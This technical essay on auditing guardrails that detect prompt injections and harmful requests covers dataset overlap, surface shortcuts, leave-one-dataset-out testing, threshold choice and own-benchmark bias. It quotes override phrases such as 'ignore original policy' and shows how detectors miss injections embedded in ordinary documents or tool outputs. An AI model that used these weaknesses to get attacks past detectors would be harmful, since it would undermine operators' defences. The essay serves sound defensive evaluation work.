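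Duplicates do the most harm when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test set. Within a test set, they mainly change how much each item counts, and the effect depends on whether the duplicates are malicious or harmless. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers of malicious prompts across datasets, finds 10.5% exact duplicates between datasets, all of them harmless prompts such as stock phrases and email headers. Harmless duplicates can't inflate a detection rate directly, but easy ones can do so indirectly by lowering the threshold.

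Repeated texts are also useful because they show whether a guardrail treats identical inputs alike, as it should. CASCADE has a rule that denies any request whose score reaches a certain level, but in the records this rule produced denials only among the first 48 requests, and the same text could get a different outcome later. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş trace this to a component that adjusts itself as requests come in, though they couldn't establish which behaviour was intended.

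### Overlap with training and reference data

The usual test for copied text is to look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that occur in both collections. For *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) needed datasets different enough to train a prompt-injection detector on some and test it on others. He compared each dataset with the others of its class (attacks or harmless texts) and admitted it only if at most 5% of its prompts shared a 13-gram with them and at most 5% had a close paraphrase in them. Two prompts counted as close paraphrases if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

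Both tests were necessary because matching 13-grams misses paraphrases. AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, shared few 13-grams with the other attack sets, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase in them. About 10% of HarmBench prompts also had one. The results also depend on the length of the n-gram. In AART, another collection of attacks, 4.73% of prompts shared a run of seven words with the other sets, but none shared a run of thirteen. A prompt of twelve words or fewer has no 13-gram, so it passes the 13-gram test even if it is an exact copy.

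Word matching can miss almost all of the overlap between training and test data when items have been translated. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares the training data of a compact LLM guardrail with its test sets. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections but 0.07% for an English set translated from the same source items.

Matching too loosely produces false alarms. When the same team lowered the minimum length to five words, the matches in one test set were eleven stock greetings and strings of filler text. A stricter rule for removing near matches from the training data also threw out too many harmless Russian examples that developers had deliberately written on the same topics as attacks. Whatever the threshold, somebody has to read a sample of the matches.

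Narendra's audit also covers only the data for his own classifier. His detector reads the internal activations of existing guard models, and the audit doesn't include the data those models were trained on. An operator who checks a guardrail from outside will often face the same limit, because the developer hasn't released the training set.

An auditor who finds overlap can delete the affected items and see whether the score falls, but the CASCADE audit shows that this check can mislead. On the Aegis-2.0 test set, 21.3% of prompts overlapped with *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s training data. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 from 82.29% to 82.30%, which does not prove that the overlap was harmless.

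Of the 561 distinct reference texts that CASCADE uses for comparison, 412 appear word for word in its test set, where they account for 609 records. Removing those records raises the detection rate slightly, from 94.77% to 94.94%, and lowers the false-positive rate from 11.70% to 9.94%. An earlier version of the audit concluded that performance didn't depend on the reference set. The latest version compares like with like, using only texts without a wrapper:

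| Texts without a wrapper | In the reference set | Not in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 92.4% of 303 | 83.2% of 642 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 21.8% of 248 | 19.0% of 526 |

CASCADE detects 92.4% of the shared attacks, about nine percentage points above its rate on similar attacks that aren't shared. This is still below its overall rate of 94.77% because nine in ten of the shared records have no wrapper, and attacks without a wrapper are the hardest to detect. Removing the shared attacks therefore raises the overall rate.

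The nine-point gap is larger than chance would easily produce, but it doesn't prove that CASCADE recognised its own reference texts. The developers may have picked clearer attacks for the reference set, which would create a gap anyway. Leaking test items on purpose is a better way to measure a causal effect. When Evertz and colleagues put 20% of the test data into a model's fine-tuning data, F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase was almost proportional to the amount leaked.

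### Can the format alone predict the label?

Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and a detector called DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware. It caught 84.6% when the malware also came from Google's store. In the first dataset, the web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

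An auditor can check a collection of texts for surface cues by training a simple classifier on features unrelated to meaning, such as length, punctuation and the first few characters. All copies of a text should go on the same side of the train-test split, or the classifier can memorise them. An AUC near 0.5 means that these features carry little information. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) does this with six surface features on 15 datasets, most of them language-understanding or truthfulness benchmarks rather than attack sets. The AUC ranges from 0.509 on PIQA to 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where the features nearly give away the answer.

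There is no fixed limit above which the AUC is too high, because some attacks do look unusual. For example, an attack may hide its instruction in a string of encoded characters, and a guardrail may reasonably use that oddity to detect it. A feature counts against a test set only if the developers added it while building the set.

In CASCADE, four of the five wrappers appear only around attacks, and the fifth appears only around harmless texts. A rule that flags any record starting with one of the four attack wrappers catches 72.84% of all attacks with no false positives, even though it ignores the embedded text. The developers' own engine of 93 patterns, run by itself, catches 61.05% of attacks and flags 6.05% of harmless texts. A wrapper-only baseline like this takes a few minutes to write, and it shows what a detector can score just by exploiting how the test set was made.

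This doesn't yet show that CASCADE itself relies on the wrappers. To test that, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used a paired design. Nearly every wrapped text also occurs by itself, so they could compare CASCADE's decisions on the same text with and without its wrapper.

| | Pairs | Flagged by itself | Flagged in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2,493 | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| Harmless texts | 747 | 21.2% | 3.2% |

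In both rows, the wrapper moves the decision towards the correct label, although the embedded text is the same. The result for harmless texts is more damaging because their wrapper is neutral and can't make them any more harmless. Yet CASCADE flagged 139 of these texts on their own and allowed them in the wrapper, and did the reverse for only 5. The result for attacks has another possible explanation, since each attack wrapper contains a suspicious phrase, such as "hidden instruction" or "ignore original policy". A wrapped attack therefore arguably contains two attacks and should be easier to catch.

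The developers can explain 22 of the 139 cases. One of CASCADE's filters searches only the first 100 characters for words like "password", and the harmless wrapper is 96 characters long, so the filter checks almost none of the wrapped text. The other 117 had been referred because of their score or a rule that overrides it, so the wrapper must have changed the result at that earlier stage.

Because wrapped attacks are easier to detect, the overall detection rate depends on how many wrapped copies the developers made. Wrapped records are 73% of the attacks. If the detection rate for each kind stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 86% with no wrapped attacks and about 97% with nine wrapped attacks for every plain one. This is the same mix effect that occurs with attack families.

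### Thresholds and what counts as a detection

The last step is to find out which data the developers used to set the threshold. If they used the test set, the reported operating point is partly fitted to it. CASCADE's developers built the system and chose its thresholds on the same 5,000 records they used to evaluate it, with no held-out data. They couldn't set some records aside afterwards without running the whole system again, because the thresholds apply to different scores from the published ones.

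Even the threshold in force was hard to establish. The published code contains four different values for the score above which CASCADE refers a request to a person, and the deployment files select one that doesn't fit the results. The developers found the right value, 0.36, from clusters of identical scores in the results, but most auditors won't have such evidence. The clusters exist because two of CASCADE's rules move some scores to fixed values that depend on the threshold.

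If a guardrail can refer an input instead of allowing or denying it, whoever calculates the detection rate must also decide whether a referral counts as a detection. The table shows the rate under both conventions, for CASCADE with and without its LLM. The 42.3% detection rate is calculated from the published counts.

| | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, referrals and denials | 94.77% | 94.77% |
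| False-positive rate, referrals and denials | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| Detection rate, denials only | 0.80% | 42.3% |
| False-positive rate, denials only | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Share of requests referred to a person | 68.5% | 38.6% |

Without the LLM, CASCADE denied 51 requests, 28 of them attacks. Almost all of the 94.77% therefore consists of requests that the guardrail referred to a person, and the figure is a detection rate for the whole system only if that person always decides correctly. Adding the LLM turns 1,492 referrals into denials, which an operator would certainly notice, but the first two rows are identical.

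Counting referrals makes sense if a reviewer is available, and counting only denials makes sense if the guardrail has to act alone. But it is misleading to compare one developer's rate that includes referrals with another's that counts only denials, or to take the detection rate from one row and the false-positive rate from another.

Two of these numbers also look worse than they should. The 0.80% reflects the denial rule that stopped triggering after 48 requests, so it may be due more to a fault than to the design. The 68.5% comes from a test set in which 70% of the records are attacks. If attacks made up 1% of requests and the other rates stayed the same, CASCADE would refer about 11% of requests, which is still a lot for someone to read.

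Developers can also be wrong about their own system. The latest version of the audit corrects claims in two earlier ones. An earlier version attributed none of the 51 denials to the filter on the first 100 characters, but the latest attributes 27 to it, including all 23 denials of harmless requests. The latest version also reports that the pattern engine tested by itself is not the one inside the full system, which undermines the original comparison between stages. The developers found both errors by comparing decisions on individual records. An outsider with only the summary rates could not have found either error.

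### The rate on new attacks

An audit can show that test items depend on one another or on the guardrail, but it can't measure the detection rate on attacks from elsewhere. The closest figures in CASCADE's records come from a subset of 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, on which CASCADE catches 85.84% of attacks and flags 21.13% of harmless texts. The developers still had access to those texts while they built the system, and many are also in its reference set. The detection rate on new attacks could well be lower, though it could be higher if real attackers mostly send crude phrases that every pattern list already contains.

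An audit that finds no overlap leaves the same uncertainty. In Narendra's comparison, four collections of indirect injections had no overlap by any of his measures, but all four could still lack the same kind of attack. Detectors and test items can also draw on the same threat list without sharing any text, so an overlap check could miss the match between MCP-Guard's detectors and the categories of MCP-AttackBench. Removing or reweighting items can't make up for attacks that nobody collected, and testing the guardrail on those attacks requires data from another source.

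## How to measure the drop on datasets the guardrail has not seen

Developers who train a guardrail usually have several datasets, so they can get a first measurement on unfamiliar data by leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it. A random split doesn't provide this measurement, because the same sources appear in both the training and test sets. Five-fold cross-validation has the same weakness. It divides the data into five random parts (folds), trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set. This makes good use of the data, but it only estimates how well the guardrail will do on more text from the same sources.

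Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) cuts between datasets instead. Given datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the developer trains $K$ versions of the guardrail. Version $f_{-i}$ learns from everything except $D_i$, and its result is

$$L_i = M(f_{-i}, D_i),$$

where $M$ is a metric such as the detection rate at a fixed threshold. The drop for $D_i$ is the difference between $L_i$ and the same metric on test items from $D_i$ when the rest of $D_i$ was in the training data.

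### The procedure

1. Find near duplicates across all the datasets, and make sure that no copy of a held-out text stays in the training data.
2. Hold out one whole source, including any other dataset derived from it.
3. Train the guardrail from scratch on the remaining sources. If it also uses reference texts or keyword lists, rebuild those without the held-out source.
4. Choose the threshold on the remaining sources and freeze it.
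5. Test on the held-out source and save the decision on every item.
6. Put that source back and repeat with the next one.
7. Report the detection rate and false-positive rate for each dataset as well as for the pool.

Deleting duplicates is enough for the first step, but grouping them also shows how much they raise the score. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's preprint about its own detector, puts two rows in the same group if they come from the same parent prompt or if their sets of five-character strings have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more. It estimates the similarity with MinHash, which is fast on large collections because it compares short fingerprints of the texts. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in one group. Grouped cross-validation then keeps each group inside a single fold. If F1 is higher with ordinary random folds than with grouped ones, the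 difference estimates how much the guardrail gained from near duplicates. This grouping misses heavy paraphrases and translations, and the preprint's headline results still come from the ungrouped folds.

In the fourth step, it is safer to set the threshold on harmless text from a second source that the classifier hasn't trained on either. A classifier tends to give low scores to harmless text that resembles its training data, so a threshold that flags 1% of such text will also be low and may flag far more than 1% of unfamiliar harmless text.

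For a co-developed benchmark, the most useful round is the one that leaves that benchmark out of training. For MCP-Guard, training the classifier only on other people's attacks would show how much of its accuracy gain depends on the benchmark's own training data. Some advantage would still remain, because the people who designed the pattern detectors would know what the benchmark contains.

### Holding out 17 datasets in turn

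In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. His detectors are linear probes (logistic regressions on an LLM's activations at the end of the user's message). He merged two password datasets because they share a system prompt, so the test had 17 rounds.

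| Model under the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last row doesn't quite add up, since its two AUCs differ by 16.9 points.)

When the Llama probe scores random pairs of one attack and one harmless text, it gives the harmless text the higher attack score in about 4 of 1,000 pairs in cross-validation and about 88 of 1,000 with the datasets held out. A conventional test set from the same sources did not show this drop. The probe's AUC on that set was 0.997, which is about 3 wrongly ranked pairs in 1,000.

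I trust the existence of the gap more than its exact size. The held-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, and this can lower the pooled figure even if each probe ranks the examples in its own dataset well. For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose the activation layer by held-out accuracy, which makes those held-out results slightly too good. The study covers light classifiers on frozen models, so the drop could be larger or smaller for a guardrail fine-tuned end to end.

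Six of the datasets have an official test split, so accuracy on that split can be compared with accuracy when the whole dataset is held out. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B. Some datasets are named after the account that published them.

| Dataset | Contents | Same source in training | Held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | attacks and harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | attacks only | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
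| Qualifire | attacks and harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | harmless only | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | attacks and harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | attacks and harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The gap for deepset is within the noise, since its test split has only 116 items. The SafeGuard result is more encouraging, because what the probe learned from the other 16 datasets was nearly enough for this one. A pooled score would hide both this success and the failure on jayavibhav. The pattern also changes from model to model. The Llama-3.1-8B probe catches 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, without having trained on it, but the Qwen-3.5-2B probe catches none.

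Fomin also compares his probes with other companies' guardrails on this collection, which he assembled himself. He writes in the introduction that the probes outperform Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and an LLM judge on indirect injections at equal false-positive rates. His tables support this for Llama Guard, at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, and for the judge, at 4.4%. But at Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 catches 37.3% of the indirect injections, while the probe catches 20.5%. The drop under LODO doesn't depend on this comparison, and it makes his own detectors look worse.

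### Single-class datasets

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five only harmless texts. In these datasets, any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. For example, the merged password set, listed above as Mosscap, contains only attacks, and each comes after the same system prompt with instructions to guard a secret word. A probe can classify them all correctly by recognising that prompt, much as a simple rule could exploit the wrappers in CASCADE's test set.

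Holding out a single-class dataset removes that shortcut but may leave a misleading one. Without Enron's harmless emails, most of the emails in the training data come from two collections made up almost entirely of attacks. This may be why the probe then flags 17.4% of the Enron emails. If so, part of the Enron gap comes from this imbalance, and a developer could reduce the gap by adding harmless emails from another source.

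Single-class datasets don't account for the whole drop, though. On five of the six mixed datasets, the average gap is still 12.5 points. (The sixth, BIPIA, is 95% attacks.)

### Measuring shortcuts inside the classifier

To see how recognisable the sources are, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset that a text came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, so people can inspect what a probe relies on. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time on these features and 89.1% on the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

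That the sources are recognisable doesn't prove that the probe uses them to predict the label. Fomin therefore measured how stable each feature's coefficient is when a dataset disappears. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient with dataset $i$ held out, then its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the feature's weight. A negative value means the feature counts towards "attack" with all the data but towards "harmless" when one dataset is held out. One feature is much more common in attacks than in harmless texts, yet it keeps only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset is held out.

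Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) are shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the share for Llama would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly identifies that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. The password set contributes six of the Llama features classed as shortcuts, more than any other source that Fomin singles out, but it is also the collection's only source of password extraction, so some of the six may be real signs of that attack.

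If the shortcuts caused the drop, removing them should help. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, the pooled AUC changed by 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. He doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last one below on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance (points) |
|---|---|
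| Penalise features that reveal the dataset to a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

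None of these remedies comes close to closing the gap. The second row is the most informative. Deleting the 16 directions that identify datasets raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and cut it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a text's source seem to overlap with those that distinguish attacks, so developers probably can't remove the bias afterwards and will need more varied data. However, Fomin tuned these remedies only moderately, and a better version of one might still work.

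### Changing one surface feature at a time

A tester can find out what a guardrail reacts to, without retraining it, by changing one feature of a text while keeping its meaning and checking whether the decision changes. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed words that are common in attacks from 113 harmless prompts. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% without them. For Prompt Guard 2, the rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The rate for a classifier from the company deepset hardly changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%, so something other than these words must trigger it. The paper also reports larger increases of 40 to 50 points, but these come from comparing two different sets of prompts, which is weaker evidence.

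The position of text in the prompt can also matter. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to resist injections. It refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones, while the original model refused 4% of the second ones. This defence is inside the main model rather than in a guardrail, but a guardrail trained on attacks that always come last could also learn to flag whatever comes last.

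These tests measure false alarms on harmless text. Biswas (2026) ran a similar test on attacks in *Confidently Wrong*, placing harmlessly worded injected instructions inside either an ordinary document or meaningless padding of the same length. ProtectAI's classifier gave the instructions an average attack score of 0.600 in 600 characters of padding and 0.007 in 600 characters of ordinary document, a difference that length can't explain. A developer who tests only bare instructions would miss this difference.

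### Carrying a frozen threshold to new data

A drop in accuracy can mean that the guardrail no longer separates attacks from harmless text, or only that the threshold is in the wrong place. In Fomin's study, the best threshold for each dataset ranges from 0.01 to 0.73. Compared with the best threshold, the default of 0.5 lowers F1 by 17 points on BIPIA but by less than one point on jayavibhav. A better threshold would therefore barely reduce the gap on jayavibhav, which is the largest in the table.

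Biswas tested three released detectors. For each one, he chose the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's dataset, then kept it fixed for everything else. There are only 399 such prompts, so each threshold depends on about four of them. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
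|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (deepset) | 45.2% / 1.0% | 46.8% / 1.0% | 16.3% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 86.4% / 1.3% | 99.0% / 16.6% | 91.7% / 19.6% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 35.0% / 39.7% | 78.3% / 14.5% | 10.0% / 2.7% |
| Hijacks in documents | 30.7% / 39.7% | 30.7% / 14.5% | 3.3% / 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

The hijacks are instructions such as "answer in emoji", which take over the model's output without containing anything harmful. ProtectAI's classifier flags clean documents more often than documents containing an attack, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag 1% of clean documents, the classifier caught under 2% of either kind of hidden attack. The larger Prompt Guard model's detection rate also falls, from 78.3% to 31.7%, when its false-positive rate is brought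 back to 1%.

Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM judge, caught only 19.5% of the hijacks at its frozen threshold, but its AUC on them was 0.909 and it flagged just 0.1% of the clean documents. Its scores still separate hijacks from clean documents fairly well, so an operator could catch more hijacks by lowering the threshold. The detection rate alone would not distinguish this failure from ProtectAI's.

Biswas also measures how confident the detectors are when they miss an attack. His severity score is the average of $1-p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. The score is always between 0.99 and 1.00, but the frozen thresholds lie between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack must have a very low $p$. How far the missed attacks fall below the threshold is more informative. Their average $p$ is about 0.001 to 0.007, often well below the threshold, so sending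 borderline scores to a reviewer would still miss many of them.

A frozen threshold can flag a different share of prompts on a new dataset even if the attacks stay the same. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set a threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the LLM whose activations it read. The threshold came from just 200 prompts, but chance would explain an error of only two or three percentage points.

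### Closed products, shared ancestors and different tasks

LODO requires retraining the guardrail once for each dataset. That takes minutes per round for a logistic regression, but it could take too much compute for a fine-tuned LLM. The developer can instead train once and test on several fixed datasets from outside the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three datasets for training and three test regimes from other sources: one of jailbreaks, one of injections mixed with harmless prompts that look like attacks, and one of injections with more ordinary harmless prompts. Because the held-out datasets don't rotate, the result depends more on which ones the developer chose.

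Outsiders can't retrain a closed product. They can test it on several datasets, but they often don't know which ones it was trained on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released detectors and found only two whose training data was public enough to audit. The training data for one of the two, PIGuard, included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. Without the audit, a buyer could easily have mistaken the 95.1% for a result on unseen data.

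Even developers may find it hard to hold out a whole source, because public datasets borrow from one another. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong et al., 2025) merged 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, and a source label in that collection can stand for a dataset, a collection of datasets or an attack method. Holding out one label may therefore leave closely related prompts under another. Fomin measured a related effect by holding out whole categories. The detection rate on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of plain harmful requests, was 71.1% when each was held out separately and 44.6% when both were held out together. Training on one evidently helped the probe detect prompts from the other. It makes sense to run LODO both by dataset and by category, since a developer can't always tell whether an operator will face a new dataset or a new kind of attack.

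Finally, a guardrail may score low on a held-out dataset because the dataset tests a different task. ProtectAI's classifier catches none of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's collection, but it is designed to detect prompt injections, which those requests don't contain. Biswas left out many of BIPIA's attacks for a similar reason. Some only ask the model to recommend a book, for example, and a guardrail is arguably right to allow that.

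The form of the input can matter as much as the definition of an attack. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Seeing the wording in training did not help PIGuard detect an attack inside a product record. Even if a dataset of short prompts is new to a guardrail, results on it can therefore be a poor guide to how well the guardrail will screen tool outputs.

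## How to compare a guardrail with its rivals on its own benchmark and on others

Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of the attacks in its developer's benchmark and 78% of those in benchmarks built by others. The developer's benchmark may favour the guardrail, or the other benchmarks may be harder. Running rival guardrails on the same benchmarks helps separate these explanations. If the rivals average 80% on the developer's benchmark and 76% on the others, their 4-point drop is a rough estimate of how much harder the others are. The guardrail drops 17 points, about 13 more than the difference in difficulty explains.

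If $G$ is the guardrail's detection rate and $R$ is the rivals' average, the own-benchmark advantage is

$$A = (G_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{own}}) - (G_{\text{other}} - R_{\text{other}}).$$

In the example, the lead falls from 15 points to 2, so $A$ is again 13. The calculation needs both brackets, but the MCP-Guard paper gives only the first because it tests the rivals only on MCP-AttackBench.

An advantage combines four measured rates, so it is noisier than any of them. With 500 attacks in each benchmark and a single rival, the 13-point advantage would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, or less if the two guardrails tend to miss the same attacks. Very high scores by the rivals also hide an advantage. If they catch 98% of the attacks in the developer's benchmark, the guardrail can't lead by more than two points there, however biased the benchmark is towards it.

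All the scores should come from one evaluation, because different teams get different results for the same model. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an F1 of 54.2% for Google's ShieldGemma-9B on the WildGuardTest prompts, but the model's F1 on them is 51.4% in the comparison below.

### Three guardrails on their own test sets

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guardrail for finance, medicine and law and compares it with older guardrails on nine benchmarks. The comparison includes, in some form, test sets released with three of the older guardrails: WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, Aegis-Guard from NVIDIA, and BeaverDam, which accompanied the BeaverTails dataset. All three guardrails screen for harmful content in general rather than for prompt injection. The paper reports only F1, so the advantages below are in F1 points and depend on false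 positives as well as the detection rate.

The first column of the table averages scores on four benchmarks that none of these guardrails came with: ToxicChat (real messages to a chatbot), OpenAI's moderation dataset, HarmBench, and XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Aegis-Guard-D and Aegis-Guard-P are the stricter and more permissive versions of one model. The last two columns use the unrounded averages.

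| Guardrail | Four other benchmarks | AegisSafetyTest2 | WildGuardTest | WildGuard's advantage over it | Aegis-Guard-D's advantage over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.0 | 80.8 | 88.7 | | 11.1 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 73.3 | 81.2 | 78.5 | −0.5 | |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 74.5 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 7.7 | |
| Llama Guard | 71.8 | 75.3 | 56.0 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 70.9 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
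| Llama Guard 3 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 71.7 | 72.2 | 51.4 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| ExpGuard | 86.0 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Average | | | | 10.8 | 8.9 |

WildGuard, for instance, leads Llama Guard 3 by 11.7 points on its own test set and by about 4 points on the four others, so its lead is nearly 8 points larger on its own.

WildGuard's average advantage of 10.8 points varies widely by rival, from 25 points over ShieldGemma to zero over Aegis-Guard-D, which is older than WildGuardTest and can't have been built with it in mind. WildGuardTest contains both plain harmful requests and disguised ones. In *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of 70.5% on the plain prompts but 32.6% on the disguised ones, while WildGuard had 91.7% and 85.5%. Much of WildGuard's advantage over the weakest rivals may therefore come from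 a real ability to recognize disguised requests. Some of it comes from training data from the same source as the benchmark, since WildGuard's F1 on the disguised prompts fell to 77.1% without its synthetic disguised examples.

Aegis-Guard-D's advantage varies less between rivals, but it does not follow the pattern expected if the test set favours the guardrail. Aegis-Guard came with the first version of the Aegis test set, and Choi and colleagues used the second, so such a bias should make the advantage larger on the first. The advantage over WildGuard is 4.3 points on the first version, according to the 2024 results, and 9.1 on the second. Both figures use the three other benchmarks that the two papers share.

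BeaverDam, which judges responses rather than prompts, is the clearest case. Its F1 is 89.9% on BeaverTails but averages 64.7% on HarmBench, AegisSafetyTest2 and WildGuardTest. Its advantage over nine rivals averages 20.6 points, and the smallest is 14.4. The nine exclude two classifiers made to score HarmBench. BeaverDam also has the best score on SafeRLHF, but overlapping teams made that dataset and BeaverTails. Counting SafeRLHF among the other benchmarks would lower the average advantage to about 15 points, so a tester should keep related datasets out of that group.

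On responses, WildGuard has almost no advantage on its own test set. The advantage is about 2 points over eight rivals in Choi and colleagues' results and −3 points over six rivals in the Qwen team's results. On prompts, the Qwen team's results give an advantage of 12 points.

### A specialist can earn its advantage

An own-benchmark advantage doesn't have to come from bias. ExpGuard is meant to be better than its rivals at specialised questions, such as a request for ways to hide "haircuts" (reductions in the value assigned to an asset), and its benchmark, ExpGuardTest, consists of such material. On prompts, ExpGuard leads WildGuard by 8.9 points on ExpGuardTest and by an average of 1.5 points across six public benchmarks, so its own-benchmark advantage is 7.4 points.

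Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without its finance, medicine and law data. Its lead over WildGuard was then 0.9 points on both ExpGuardTest and the public benchmarks, so the specialised data accounts for all of its extra lead on ExpGuardTest prompts. But the training and test prompts come from the same process, in which GPT-4o wrote requests around technical terms from Wikipedia and three other LLMs labelled them. ExpGuard may have learned to recognise harmful financial requests, or only GPT-4o's way of writing them. Testing it on financial requests from another source could show which.

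The result is different for responses, where ExpGuard's advantage over WildGuard is 15.6 points and removing the specialised data leaves it at 15.5. WildGuard seems to be a poor comparison, since it scores only 62.8% on the medical responses. Aegis-Guard-D scores 87.2% on ExpGuardTest responses, against WildGuard's 77.4%, and ExpGuard's advantage over it is −7.7 points. A developer who reports the advantage over a single rival can therefore get a large positive number or a negative one from the same results. It is better to publish the advantage over every rival, as well as the average.

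### What an average over many datasets can fix

Averaging scores over many benchmarks limits how much a guardrail can gain from its own. A 20-point advantage on one of 40 equally weighted datasets raises the average by half a point, but on one of three it adds almost seven. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, gives equal weight to ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest. WildGuard is one of the models compared, so a third of its headline score comes from its own test set.

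GuardBench (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was an early attempt to pool on a large scale. It covered 40 datasets and 13 models, though Harsh and colleagues point out that most of the models were versions of Llama Guard or older moderation classifiers. A public leaderboard followed. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, against 82% for the best model from NVIDIA or Meta. (IBM doesn't say what the percentages measure.)

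This is better evidence than a ranking on IBM's own data would be. Five of the datasets were new, and an IBM researcher said the models did well on benchmarks the team had not tried before. The models' guardrail training used only English data, but the benchmark also includes French, German, Italian and Spanish.

However, the ranking didn't carry over to a different pool. In the later comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Granite Guardian came fifth of 14 by detection rate. It caught 68.8% of harmful prompts and flagged 36% of harmless ones, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety came second, catching 77.3% and flagging 39%. The two comparisons cover different model versions, so both results can be right, but a buyer who saw only one could choose the wrong guardrail.

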